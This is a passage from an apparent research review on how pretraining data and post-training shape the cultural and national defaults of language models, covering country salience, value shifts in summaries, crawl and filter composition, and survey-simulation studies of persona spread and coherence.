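| Gemma 2 9B | 95 → 136 | 0.70 → 0.71 | 24 → 33 |

By this measure, tuning narrowed the spread in eight of the 11 base models and widened it in the other three. The main finding still holds for most of the models, but Gemma-2-9B is not the only exception.

The United States was already the most mentioned country in nine of the 11 base models, so that part of the concentration didn't begin with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised mentions of Japan in all eight pairs, from 148 to 341 on average. Mentions of the United States rose in four pairs and fell in the other four, including a drop from 606 to 386 in Qwen2.5 72B.

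Results from the OLMo models suggest that which country a model favours depends on the fine-tuning data. During supervised fine-tuning, mentions of the United States in OLMo-2-7B rose from 97 to 520, while mentions of Japan rose from 64 to 130. In Olmo-3-7B, mentions of Japan rose from 35 to 395, while mentions of the United States rose only from 186 to 212. The same institute made both models, and neither base model favoured Japan.

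The base models were given a different prompt, which makes the comparison less secure. It contained four solved examples, two of which had a country as the answer, and the researchers treated any reply that copied an example's country as missing. Base Llama 3.1 70B had 783 missing responses, compared with 13 for the tuned version. It still produced more than 1,200 mentions of just twelve countries, so many of its replies apparently named several, perhaps because the model kept writing after it had answered. That would make its spread look more even. The researchers also gave tuned OLMo models the base models' prompt. The United States and Japan remained prominent, so the prompt alone probably doesn't explain the result.

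CROQ's results in other languages come only from assistants. In most languages, the majority of their mentions went to countries where the language is official. The assistants tended to name more places in languages with a larger share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages (rank correlation 0.843). They named an average of 157 places in English, which makes up about 45% of the archive, and 38 in Amharic, which makes up 0.003%.

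Pretraining is only one possible explanation for this. Many of the smaller languages have most of their speakers in one country, so replies in those languages would naturally stay there. The assistants also failed more often in some of these languages, and nearly a third of their Hausa replies named no identifiable place.

### Retelling foreign texts

The 2021 GPT-3 study mentioned earlier examined values in a base model without a questionnaire. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) gives the details. The team, whose members came from ten countries, had the model summarize short passages from laws, speeches and philosophical works, then judged whether the summaries kept the values of the originals.

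The best-known case is Australia's firearms legislation, which makes gun ownership a privilege that depends on public safety. Four of six summaries kept that idea reasonably well. One blamed the Greens, a political party. Another warned that the law would lead to "the end of the right to self-defense" and urged Australians to get their representatives to vote against it.

Other texts changed more often:

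- Simone de Beauvoir wrote ironically about men who want a woman to resist before she submits. Only three of nine summaries kept the criticism. One turned it into dating advice about why women find "nice guys" boring.
- Angela Merkel defended Germany's reception of refugees as a constitutional duty. Six of 20 summaries were faithful, and about half changed the values, for example by calling for limits on immigration.
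- A French government text presented secularism as a source of unity and individual freedom. Only one of 12 summaries kept that framing, and several others described Islam or Muslims as a threat.

Texts from international bodies changed less. The researchers judged that seven of eight summaries kept the values of a United Nations passage on women's right to decide how many children to have. They suggest that such texts were harder to reinterpret because many countries helped draft them, or because they use the careful language of consensus.

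The cases show that a base model can replace a text's values with different ones, but they are much weaker evidence that the replacements were American. The warning about gun confiscation does sound like American politics. But Germans also argued for limits on immigration in 2015, and hostility to Islam has a long history in French debates about secularism. Some of the summaries that Johnson and colleagues attribute to American influence were in German or French, so their most likely source is a German or French author.

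GPT-3 may have been imitating a forum comment rather than summarizing. One of the two prompts ended in "TL;DR", which people on web forums write before a short version of a long post, often with their own opinion mixed in. After a gun law and that cue, an angry comment is a plausible continuation. The output would then reflect who tends to comment on gun laws in English. That is still a fact about the model's default, but a narrower one than a general tendency to Americanize foreign values.

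The design can't separate these explanations. The team selected texts where they expected a conflict, ran most of them only six to 12 times, and discussed the outputs together instead of having independent judges rate them blind. They picked the published examples to illustrate changes. OpenAI was also updating the model during the tests, and nobody can repeat them because that version no longer exists. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge most of this, but argue that rare outputs are worth studying because a fault in one summary out of six would affect many users. That is a good reason to report the gun example, but it doesn't show how common such changes are.

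A comparison with American texts would have helped. The one American text the team describes is a speech by Malcolm X about both parties' betrayal of Black voters, which GPT-3 summarized as an attack on the Democrats as the party of slavery. GPT-3 could evidently distort American values as well as foreign ones. Whether it preserved the values in the international texts is also a matter of judgment. A UNESCO passage required people who build AI to reduce its environmental harm, but one summary the team counted as faithful called AI "a powerful tool for tackling climate change".

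### Facts, examples and values come apart

These defaults don't agree with each other, which suggests that no single American persona lies behind them all. Falcon 3 had almost no US bias in LocQA, yet when Nayeem and Rafiei asked a smaller Falcon 3 model encyclopaedic questions in English, about 74% of its answers were in American English. Tuned models add American facts to their answers but pick Japan as a cultural example. Japan may simply be a popular choice for someone who wants an interesting example, so a model's choice of Japan or the United States as an example is weak evidence that it holds that country's values.

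Two recent studies measure something closer to values, but their results differ, and both apparently tested assistants rather than base models. *The Culture Within* (2026) compared the behaviour that models described in everyday situations with documented norms from many countries. When the prompt named no country, the models' descriptions best matched the norms of English-speaking countries. Naming the country raised the overall match by 14.5 to 22.8 percentage points. The improvement was mostly for other countries, but a gap of about seven to nine points remained between the two groups.

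*LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) asked models about subjective concepts, which have no correct answer. The researchers added "I am from ..." to a neutral conversation and counted how often each model's answer changed. They assumed that fewer changes meant the model's default was already closer to that culture. The United States was not the closest culture for any model. It was the most distant for a Qwen model and a Gemma model, and China was the closest for the Qwen model.

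The two results may be compatible. A model's neutral answer could be a bland compromise that suits English-speaking countries better than others but still changes a lot when the user claims to be American, because the model then emphasizes what is distinctively American. Veselovsky and colleagues similarly found that models answering in English did noticeably worse on questions about American culture when the prompt didn't mention the United States. A small change is also ambiguous, since a model may keep its answer because it has learned little about the country.

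For base models, the evidence on facts and spelling is fairly good, and that on salience is reasonable but limited to English. The evidence on values measured without a questionnaire is a few dozen summaries by one early model. Facts are a poor substitute for values because they vary little within a country. A rural pastor and a law student in the United States would both call 911 but may well disagree about divorce, so a model that writes "911" could have learned to sound like either of them.

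## How does the training text shape these defaults?

Before a group's writing can shape a base model's defaults, a crawler has to collect it, the developer's filters have to let it through, and the developer has to decide how many times to repeat it. Roughly,

a group's share of the training text ∝ pages written × fraction crawled × fraction kept × times repeated

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose one group writes 90 of every 100 pages and another writes 10. The crawler collects half of the first group's pages and 30% of the second's, and the filters keep 40% and 20% of those. That leaves 18 pages and 0.6 of a page, so the second group has fallen from 10% of the text to about 3%, although no single step looks drastic.

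How much a group influences an answer depends on the language of the prompt as well as the group's share of the training text. For example, English text affects the answer to a Danish prompt only if the model carries over what it learned from English.

### Who gets into the crawl

Most open training sets start from Common Crawl, a web archive run by a nonprofit of the same name. The nonprofit reports that the archive supplied more than 80% of GPT-3's training tokens. It also cites a Mozilla Foundation study of 47 language models from 2019 to 2023, at least 64% of which had trained on filtered versions of the archive.

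*How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) lists each language's share of the archive's pages and its share of speakers worldwide. The last column here divides the first figure by the second:

| Language | Common Crawl pages (%) | Speakers (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42.1 | 18.5 | 2.3 |
| Russian | 6.5 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| German | 5.7 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
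| Japanese | 5.6 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| Chinese | 5.6 | 14.3 | 0.4 |
| Spanish | 4.4 | 6.8 | 0.6 |
| Arabic | 0.7 | 4.1 | 0.2 |

English made up 40.6% of the July 2026 crawl, according to *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026). Relative to its number of speakers, English is less over-represented than German or Japanese, but it dominates because it has far more speakers, many of whom learned it as a second language.

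These figures describe the archive, which differs from the web as a whole. OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, estimates in *WWW State of Multilingualism* that about 20% of the web is in English and about 19% in Chinese. Part of the difference may arise because the crawler prioritizes sites near the web's well-linked core. Language-detection software also introduces errors. *M-GATE* (2026) warns that the archive's figures probably undercount languages in other scripts, such as Khmer.

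A page's language is also a poor guide to where it was written. In Common Crawl's 2026 statistics, 29.7% of pages have European web addresses, 8.9% Asian and 0.6% African. Another 45% have addresses ending in .com or .net and could come from anywhere. A Nigerian's English-language blog on a .com site is therefore counted as English but not assigned to any country.

In small languages, a government may write much of the web text that crawlers collect. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) measured how much of FineWeb-2, a large public collection of non-English web text, comes from state media. The share was 17.8% for Uyghur, 8.3% for Turkmen and 7.8% for Belarusian, mostly from outlets that a state controls. It was only 0.2% for Chinese, because there is so much other Chinese text. A model that favors the government when writing in Turkmen may have learned the language's web text accurately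 and still be a poor guide to what Turkmens think.

Chatbots now write part of the web too. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimated how many Common Crawl pages contain text that AI wrote or edited. In February 2023, the share was 2.2 percentage points higher among English-only pages than among bilingual ones. By August 2026, the difference had grown to 12.7 points, so at least one English-only page in eight contained such text. Like the instruction data in midtraining, this text can give a recent base model some of an assistant's values before post-training.

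### What the filters remove

Developers usually sort pages by language first, which can remove text by the writers least represented in a model's training data. Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026) gives the example of an English citation about the names of Nigeria's states, which existing software labelled as Dagbani, a language of northern Ghana. A developer collecting English text would have lost it. One example doesn't show how often this happens, but the best of eight systems scored only 60 out of 100 on the project's test of 109 languages.

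Next come filters for quality. Three older audits looked at whom they favour:

- In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge and colleagues examined C4, a training set that Google made from a single Common Crawl snapshot. C4 left out every page containing a word from a list of banned words. This removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only about 6% in White-aligned English.
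- In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the filter described for GPT-3, which preferred text resembling Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to. They tried it on American high school newspapers. Papers from larger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher.
- In *AboutMe* (2024), Lucy and colleagues used website owners' descriptions of themselves to see whose sites ten filters would remove. Some quality filters mainly selected topics, and language filters overlooked English text from some regions of the world.

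Newer pipelines rely less on word lists and more on trained classifiers. A widely used one, FineWeb-Edu, scores how educational a page is. Its developers trained it on ratings from a Llama 3 assistant, so a post-trained model's judgments help determine which text later base models are trained on.

The classifier still responds to style. Common Crawl (2026) describes research in which rewriting documents in the style of Wikipedia reversed FineWeb-Edu's decision on about 7% of them. It also mentions Gaperon, a French and English project, which found that such classifiers consistently give top scores to questions from AI benchmarks. A sermon or a family quarrel on a forum probably passes less easily than text that reads like an encyclopaedia or an exam.

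None of these studies trained models on the same text with and without a filter and compared their values, so they do not show that filters make base models more Western or more liberal. A filter that removes forum arguments removes opinions on both sides. It could also make the model worse at reproducing what ordinary people say anywhere, including in the United States, without changing which country the model resembles most.

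### How developers mix the sources

About three quarters of Olmo 3's main pretraining text comes from English web pages in Common Crawl, and most of the rest is scientific papers and code. When the model is prompted in another language, its response is therefore based on little training text in that language.

The Swiss model Apertus is deliberately multilingual, with about 40% of its pretraining text in languages other than English. Much of this text comes from FineWeb-2, where *Apertus* (2025) reports that 13.3% of documents are in Russian, 12.7% in Mandarin, 9.4% in German and 1.3% in Standard Arabic. For 20 large languages, the team kept only the top 10% or 33% of documents by quality score. It sampled the other languages at random. The German text was therefore selected for quality, while the Belarusian text is a random sample of what was available online, including state media. Differences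 between the model's German and Belarusian personas could come from this filtering as well as from differences between the two populations.

Less has been published about the training text of Chinese models. Alibaba's report on Qwen3 gives a total of 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects, including some synthetic text from earlier Qwen models, but no breakdown by language. Outsiders therefore can't check whether Chinese chat models answer like Americans because they were trained mostly on English text.

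### Tracing foods back to documents

The most direct evidence linking training documents to output concerns food and clothing. In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) studied OLMo-7B, an early base model in the Olmo series whose training text anyone can search. They had it continue sentences such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat", collecting 300 continuations for each of 110 cultures. They did the same for clothing, and used another model to extract the foods and clothes mentioned in the continuations.

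They then asked whether the model had memorized the link between an item and a culture. A training document counts as relevant if it contains both and passes one of two tests:

- It mentions the culture at least as often as all other cultures combined, and the two terms are close enough for the model to read them together.
- It mentions the culture at least half as often as all the others combined, and the two terms are within two sentences of each other.

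The score for a culture and an item is

score = relevant documents / all documents that contain the item

An item counts as memorized for a culture if that culture's score is at least 2.6 standard deviations above the average for all the cultures to which the model assigned the item. Miso soup meets this threshold for Japan, but chicken is too common everywhere to meet it for any culture.

The number of memorized items correlated with the number of training documents that mention the culture, at 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. Conference slides by Li and colleagues show that individual countries fit this pattern only loosely. Mexico has 60.3 million documents and 57 memorized foods, while China has almost three times as many documents but only 58 foods. Trinidad and Tobago, with 2.6 million documents, and New Zealand, with 31.4 million, both have no memorized foods.

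Li and colleagues don't explain New Zealand's zero, but their rule makes it unsurprising. All cultures' scores for a food have the same denominator, so the culture with the most relevant documents scores highest. A country that shares its cuisine with a larger one will usually score lower. New Zealanders eat roast lamb, fish and chips and pavlova, but Australians eat all three too, and the British eat at least the first two.

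The threshold is also harder to reach when cultures share a food. If the model gave a food to n cultures, and k of them have equal scores while the rest score zero, each of the k lies √((n − k)/k) standard deviations above the average. When only one culture scores above zero, it reaches 2.6 once the model has given the food to about eight cultures. When two cultures share the food, that number rises to about 16, and with three it rises to about 24. For foods given to five cultures or fewer, the researchers credit the highest-scoring culture, which would often be Australia or Britain.

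The zero is therefore poor evidence that OLMo knows nothing about New Zealand. The method measures how distinctive a country's food is in the training text as well as how much text there is about the country. The United States, one of the most frequently mentioned countries, shows the same effect. Only 3% of the model's answers about American clothes were memorized items, and nearly all the rest were things like jeans and T-shirts that the model names for every country.

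The method itself also produces part of the 0.67. A frequently mentioned culture is more likely to appear near any given food, so it wins more comparisons regardless of what the model has learned. A better test would compare the model's answers with a list of foods that people in each country drew up without consulting the training text.

Two other results depend less on that rule. Just 98 foods, such as rice and chicken, made up 79% of the food items in the model's answers, even though every prompt named a culture. The more often a culture was mentioned, the more often its foods tended to appear in answers about other cultures (correlation 0.72). For Trinidad, the model offered chow mein, chicken tikka masala and channa (chickpeas). The method assigns channa to Pakistan, but many Trinidadians have Indian ancestry and channa is a staple there, so a food the method assigns to another culture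 isn't always a wrong answer.

If values work the same way, common attitudes in the training text would influence a persona even when the prompt names its country, and a persona from a small country would express the opinions of a larger neighbour. The study doesn't test this, and values may work differently, because one sentence can link miso soup to Japan, while a nation's view of divorce is spread over many documents that never mention the nation.

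### Do more languages bring more cultures?

Training text in more languages covers more places. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to tag 860,000 documents from a pretraining collection in 80 languages. About 65% contained something specific to a culture, such as a holiday or a local dish. As they added languages one by one, the number of places kept rising, but the proportion of cultural text levelled off. This fits the CROQ test, where assistants named more countries in languages with more web text.

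Coverage of places remained uneven. The 50 places mentioned most in the cultural text included only one African and one South American country, according to *The Culture Funnel* (2026), a summary from Cohere, the company behind the study. India came first, probably in part because it has many languages and the researchers took 10,000 documents from each language other than English. Most of those languages would make up a much smaller share of a real training mix.

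Most tags marked facts and general references, and far fewer marked preferences or social norms. The tagger also agreed poorly with human annotators on the type of cultural content in English, scoring 0.27 where 1 is perfect agreement. So the study is better evidence about how often text mentions Diwali than about how much a model learns from that text about the values of people who celebrate the festival.

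Sahu and colleagues found much less cultural content in post-training data than in pretraining data. It made up 12% of the supervised fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, even with code left out, and under 1% of a set for teaching reasoning. They tagged whole documents for pretraining but only the users' prompts for post-training, which exaggerates the drop because a longer text is more likely to mention something cultural. Still, most of a model's opportunities to learn about a subject such as Nepalese customs come during pretraining.

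Text in a language can also be about another culture. *Camellia* (Naous, Savit and colleagues, 2025) tested four models, at least two of them post-trained, in nine Asian languages. It measured the probabilities the models assigned to names, dishes and other items in sentences from social media, such as one in Korean about what the writer must try when visiting Korea. Only a local item made sense in these sentences, but the models assigned a higher probability to a Western item than to a local one in 30 to 40% of cases. Picking at random would give 50%, so the models used the context, but not reliably.

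The main evidence on values is *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm et al.), which asked tuned models to imagine the opinions of ten random people. It compared how well models matched survey answers with how well they handled each language. In Google's Gemma family, models that were better at a language also matched its speakers better, in all four languages tested. The results for OpenAI's models and for OLMo were inconsistent, which suggests that being good at a language doesn't guarantee a match with its speakers' values.

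Even in Gemma, larger models may match Danes better simply because their answers are less noisy. An earlier version of Rystrøm and colleagues' paper, which did not include OLMo, found that a model's consistency across repeated questions predicted its match with people better than its language skill did. The countries are also hard to tell apart, since the answers from most pairs of countries correlate at between 0.7 and 0.95.

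The researchers used Danish and Dutch prompts to test whether a model's values come from pretraining or post-training. They reasoned that if values come from pretraining, a Danish prompt should produce Danish values, because nearly everyone who writes Danish lives in Denmark. If values come from mostly English post-training, the answers should look American. But this assumes that a base model answers Danish questions using only what it learned from Danish text. If it also uses what it learned from English text, pretraining alone could produce American values in Danish.

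### Three models with different amounts of Japanese

A Japanese study suggests that models do mix their languages in this way. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, in *What Language Do Japanese-specialized Large Language Models Think in?*, compared three models:

- Llama 2, which Meta trained mainly on English;
- Swallow, which is Llama 2 with further pretraining in Japanese;
- LLM-jp, whose developers trained it from scratch on a balance of English and Japanese.

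The researchers wrote 49 questions whose answers differ between Japan and the United States, such as when the school year starts (April in Japan, September in the United States). They asked each question in Japanese about "this country", without naming it. To see how the answer formed, they used the logit lens, which converts a model's internal state after each layer into token probabilities, as if that layer were the last.

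Llama 2 reached the American answer in its middle layers, then moved towards the Japanese one. Swallow produced a mixture of the two, and American answers had no effect on LLM-jp. This pattern is consistent with the American default coming from the training text. The comparison between Llama 2 and Swallow is more convincing than the one with LLM-jp, because Swallow started as Llama 2 and differs mainly in its added Japanese training text.

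However, the researchers recorded the American answers in English and the Japanese answers in Japanese, so some of the apparent American lean may be a preference for English words. Llama 2's middle layers mostly use English words, and the test would not have counted "April" in English as the Japanese answer. The questions are also about facts, such as the highest mountain, not values. Still, the result suggests that when a country builds on a foreign base model, further pretraining in the local language weakens the original defaults without removing them.

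### Models trained only on old text

Models trained only on text from before a certain year offer a more drastic test of whether values follow the training text. A team centred at the University of Zurich has built a family of four-billion-parameter models called Ranke-4B, trained on about 80 billion tokens of historical text. The versions have cutoffs in 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946, so their pretraining data contains no modern web text or chatbot output. If the 1913 version expressed present-day views on women's work or empire, something other than the historical text would have to explain it.

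The developers expect the opposite and warn that the models reproduce the racism, antisemitism and misogyny of their sources. That would support the idea that values follow the text, but it would not show that the models resemble the people of the time. Surviving books and newspapers overrepresent educated men even more than the web overrepresents the rich, and nobody ran representative opinion polls in 1913. The 1939 and 1946 models are more promising for this comparison because Gallup began polling Americans in 1935. A researcher could ask them those early questions and compare their answers with the poll results.

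## How wide a range of cultural personas does a base model contain?

The answer depends on what a model has to do to count as containing a persona. There are at least four possible tests, each stricter than the one before:

- Shift: the model's answers change when the prompt names a group.
- Average: they move to roughly the group's real average.
- Spread: they vary as much as the answers of the group's members do.
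- Coherence: answers to different questions go together as they do among real people.

Coherence is the hardest, as an invented example shows. Half of a country's people accept divorce and half call religion very important, but only 10% do both and 10% do neither. A model that pairs the answers at random puts 25% of its simulated people in each of the four combinations. It matches the country's average and spread on both questions, but has 2.5 times as many devout people who accept divorce as the country does.

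Base models pass the shift test for well-documented groups and get partway to the right averages. Much of the spread across countries in the best-known result is probably noise, even though the result looks like a pass. There is little evidence on coherence outside the United States.

### GPT-3 and American voters

The idea that one base model contains many populations became popular with GPT-3. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) argued that the model has many biases, and that a suitable prompt can select a particular group's. They used the untuned version with 175 billion parameters. For each participant in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, they wrote a first-person backstory with details such as race, age, party, ideology and church attendance. They compared the probabilities the model gave to the candidates' names after words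 such as "In 2016, I voted for".

This method takes the persona weights in the mixture formula from a survey and only the personas' answers from the model. It therefore tests the model's range separately from its default.

GPT-3's estimates of the Republican vote share were within six percentage points of what participants reported. The model's estimate was 39% in 2012, compared with the reported 40%, 43% in 2016, compared with 48%, and 47% in 2020, compared with 41%. Its training text ended in 2019, so it can't have memorized the 2020 result. The model also matched 85% to 89% of individual votes.

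Much of that success may come from the party named in the backstory. In a choice between two candidates, the model matched the votes of 97% of strong partisans in all three elections, but only 59%, 62% and 53% of independents. Argyle and colleagues point out that independents are hard for anyone to predict, but a model would do well on this test if it had learned little more than that people vote for their own party.

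In another experiment, GPT-3 simulated partisans and listed four words to describe each party's supporters, as real survey participants had done. Readers judged 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's to be written by humans. They guessed the writer's party correctly for 60.1% of the human lists and 52.8% of GPT-3's, both above the 33% expected by chance.

Argyle and colleagues also tested coherence by giving GPT-3 a participant's real answers to 11 questions and having it predict the twelfth. They then measured how strongly each pair of answers went together using Cramér's V, which is 0 for unrelated answers and 1 when one answer fully determines the other. On average, Cramér's V for GPT-3's answers differed from the survey's by only 0.026. But the model only had to add one answer that fitted 11 real ones, which is much easier than inventing a whole coherent person.

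All of this concerns one country, and a subject on which there is an enormous amount of English text.

### Moving towards the right average

Newer base models also respond to group labels. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested three base models and their post-trained versions on 59 Pew questions about the economy. Each prompt named either one of six American groups, such as Republicans, Protestants or people with high incomes, or no group. The models replied in their own words, as if in an interview, and another model sorted the replies into the answer options. This avoids the option letters that make base models' multiple-choice answers almost random.

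To measure shift, the researchers compared the distance between each pair of groups in the models' answers with the distance in the real survey answers. The base models ranked the 15 pairs much as the survey did, with rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.75, but understated the differences between groups, which were only about 70% as large as in the survey. The post-trained models ranked the pairs less accurately (0.35 to 0.59) and exaggerated the differences to about twice their real size.

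The base models did less well at matching each group's answers. By Wasserstein distance, which takes the order of the options into account, they were closer to the real answers than a guess giving every option an equal share in 20 of 21 comparisons. On a measure that ignores order, they beat that guess in only 11. They tended to land near the right part of the scale without getting the share for each option right.

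The cross-country evidence comes mainly from tuned models. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* reports that when a prompt names a country, the answers consistently fall short of that country's real position. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) compared simulated and real averages for the 27 countries of the European Union. On one index, the best model's averages correlated with the real ones at 0.727, but their levels were inaccurate.

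Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, compared simulated people from 14 countries. Their diversity score is higher the more two people from different countries disagree. It was 37.9 for real survey participants and between 17.5 and 31.2 for six models. (The paper calls these "base" models, but they are instruction-tuned models that the researchers had not yet fine-tuned on cultural data.)

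The low diversity scores may mean that the simulated countries had too little internal disagreement, rather than that they were too similar to each other. The score rises when people within a country disagree, as well as when countries differ. If two countries both split evenly between "yes" and "no", a random person from one will disagree with a random person from the other half the time, even though the countries are identical. The low scores may therefore be compatible with the exaggerated group differences that Grief-Albert and colleagues found in tuned models, although the two results seem to conflict.

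### Twelve countries and one base model

The most direct evidence on spread across countries comes from Ziaei, who followed Meta's Llama 3.1 70B from the base model through the three stages of Tulu 3, a post-training process from the Allen Institute for AI. Ziaei ran each version through the survey simulation described earlier, with 10,000 respondent–question pairs. The six questions were about the importance of family, whether men make better political leaders, confidence in religious institutions and in the government, and whether homosexuality and wife-beating are justifiable.

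The WEIRD group consisted of Australia, Germany, Great Britain, the Netherlands and the United States. The other countries were Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria.

| Training stage | Accuracy | Wasserstein distance (lower is better) | Dispersion ratio, WEIRD | Dispersion ratio, other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 50.3% | 0.52 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After SFT | 51.2% | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
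| After DPO | 49.7% | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.45 |

The base model's answers varied more than people's did, by about the same amount for WEIRD and non-WEIRD countries. SFT cut the dispersion ratio by a third for the WEIRD countries and by nearly two-thirds for the others, and the later stages restored little of it. Most of the other post-trained models in the study also had less spread for non-WEIRD countries. The exception was Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 9B, where the gap between the two groups was at most 0.08.

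In an extreme case, GPT-4o's answers to the question about wife-beating did not vary within any country. Kenyans' real answers averaged 3.44 on a ten-point scale where 1 means "never justifiable", with a standard deviation of 2.95.

The study does not establish that the base model contains personas for everyone and that post-training erases those from outside the West. The base model's Wasserstein distance was the lowest of the 16 models, which seems to support this view. But its accuracy was below the 52.6% that comes from always giving each question's most common answer, regardless of the respondent.

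### How noise can look like diversity

The dispersion ratio and Wasserstein distance compare whole populations, so they can't show whether each person is given the right view. Suppose 60 of 100 people in a country answer "yes" and 40 answer "no", and someone shuffles the answers and hands them back at random. The shuffled answers get perfect scores, with a dispersion ratio of 1 and a Wasserstein distance of 0. But on average only 52 people get an answer that matches their own, fewer than the 60 who would if everyone were given "yes".

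A model that draws its answers at random from the correct distribution can therefore have low accuracy. But Ziaei used greedy decoding, so the base model always gave its most probable answer. If its probabilities had matched how often each kind of person gives each answer, this would have been the most accurate strategy possible with the information in the prompt. The prompts named the country, so the model should have easily beaten a rule that always gives the country's most common answer, which ignores everything else about the person and is right 63.2% of the time. The model's probabilities were evidently a poor guide to which people give which answers.

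The base model still did better than random guessing, which would be right about 20% of the time because four of the questions have four options and two have ten. It may have learned, for instance, that nearly everyone values family, but not much about how Ethiopians and Australians differ.

The amount of spread also points to noise. The ideal predictor described earlier has a dispersion ratio of about 0.31, so differences between the personas explain roughly 0.31² ≈ 0.10 of the human variance. The base model's answers had 1.22² ≈ 1.49 times the human variance. Even if the model had captured every real difference between the personas at its proper size, those differences would account for only about 6% of the variance in its answers, and the rest would be exaggeration or noise.

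SFT may have erased real variety among Nigerians and Kenyans. Or the base model may have reacted noisily to everyone, and SFT removed the noise, leaving more distinctions among Westerners because those were the ones the model had learned. The personas themselves don't explain the gap, because an ideal predictor's ratio would average 0.34 in the WEIRD countries and 0.28 in the others. Choosing between these explanations would require checking, within each country, whether the base model's answers rise and fall with those of the people it is simulating, which Ziaei's four measures don't do.

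A further experiment in the same study shows that a model can have similar dispersion ratios for both groups of countries and still answer less accurately. GPT-4o first answered as usual, with ratios of 0.77 for the WEIRD countries and 0.49 for the others. It then gave a probability for each possible answer, and a program drew one at random according to those probabilities. The ratios rose to 1.32 and 1.35. The gap disappeared, as in the base model, but accuracy fell from 51.2% to 39.5%, and the answers about family had twice the spread of human answers.

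Other limits make the result hard to generalize:

- It concerns only one base model.
- All the prompts were in English.
- The personas already state values. One describes an Australian as "strongly traditional and authority-respecting" and says how far he has moved from survival to self-expression values. The answers to two of the six test questions, on male leaders and homosexuality, help determine that last description.

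The study therefore tests whether a model can turn a description of someone's values into survey answers. A model could do this well for a Nigerian even if it had learned nothing about what Nigerians tend to value.

### Describing a spread and producing it

A model can also fail the spread test even when it is given the right distribution. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told models how often to give each answer and ran each prompt 200 times. The three base models, with seven or eight billion parameters, did reasonably well with a coin toss, a 70/30 choice and an even choice among five numbers. All three failed when the five options had unequal probabilities. They might have failed simply because base models aren't trained to follow instructions.

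The tuned versions were worse on average in all three families. In OLMo-2, the share of answers that went to the wrong option grew at every stage, from 24% in the base model to 32% after SFT, 41% after DPO and 44% after reinforcement learning. GPT-4o gave the same answer nearly every time, yet it could write out the target distribution almost perfectly.

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, found something similar with real survey questions. They asked three tuned models which answer was most common in a particular country, and also had them answer as someone from that country. The two answers differed for 37% of World Values Survey questions. Narrow or wrong answers from a tuned model therefore don't show that it has lost information the base model had.

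### Do the answers hang together?

A base model may continue as a different speaker in each run. If a researcher asks about divorce in one run and religion in another, the answers may not form a coherent set of views, even if the model portrays each speaker accurately. To keep the speaker the same, the researcher has to ask both questions in a single document or describe the speaker in enough detail in the prompt.

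*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) scores coherence by comparing the correlations between WVS questions in simulated and real data, with a lower and an upper benchmark. For the lower benchmark, the researchers shuffle the data so that every question keeps its own averages but loses its correlation with the others. For the upper one, they split the real participants in half and compare the halves, since a simulation can't be expected to match the participants more closely than the two halves match each other.

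According to the review of earlier work in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), neither persona prompts nor fine-tuning has so far reproduced the correlations in the WVS. Detailed backstories also leave errors, including in a study that Grief-Albert and colleagues note deliberately used base models. Simulated people often answer too consistently, as if everyone had a tidy ideology. A statistical method that uses no language model does as well as the best simulated respondents.

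Comparing scores between two languages adds another difficulty, because psychologists consider the comparison valid only if the questions group together in the same way in both. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) points out that this problem arises in two ways when a model trained mostly on English is questioned in Lithuanian.

### Local knowledge inside the models

A model could hardly have an accurate local persona without local knowledge, so researchers have also looked for that knowledge inside the networks. Most of this work is on tuned models. Veselovsky and colleagues tested only one base model, the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They left it out of their story-writing test, and the model whose internals they studied, Gemma 2 9B, was a tuned one.

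In that model, they recorded the internal activations for questions with and without a statement such as "I live in Turkey". The average difference between the two is called a steering vector. Adding it to the activations while the model answers a question that names no country makes Turkish answers more likely. When the model had to guess which of two cities the user lived in, steering raised the share of local answers from 43% to 80%. Naming the country raised it to 100%.

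A vector made only from questions about first names also worked on questions about customs, which suggests that the model represents "Turkish" as something broader than a list of facts. But the vectors may work partly by pushing the model away from American answers in general. For Russia, a vector averaged from other countries raised the share of local answers from 55% to 69%, compared with 74% for country-specific vectors.

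Naming a country in the prompt also made the models' stories more alike, and GPT-4o rated them as more stereotypical. Steered stories were more varied and less stereotypical. Gemma therefore contained richer information about these cultures than its stories showed when the prompt named the country.

Yu, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Entangled in Representations*, developed a method called Culturescope to see which cultures a model mixes up. It works in three steps:

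1. The model answers a question, such as where Greeks like to go on holiday in their own country.
2. The researchers copy the activations behind the answer into a second prompt, which makes the model list related cultural items.
3. They discard items that have little to do with the question.

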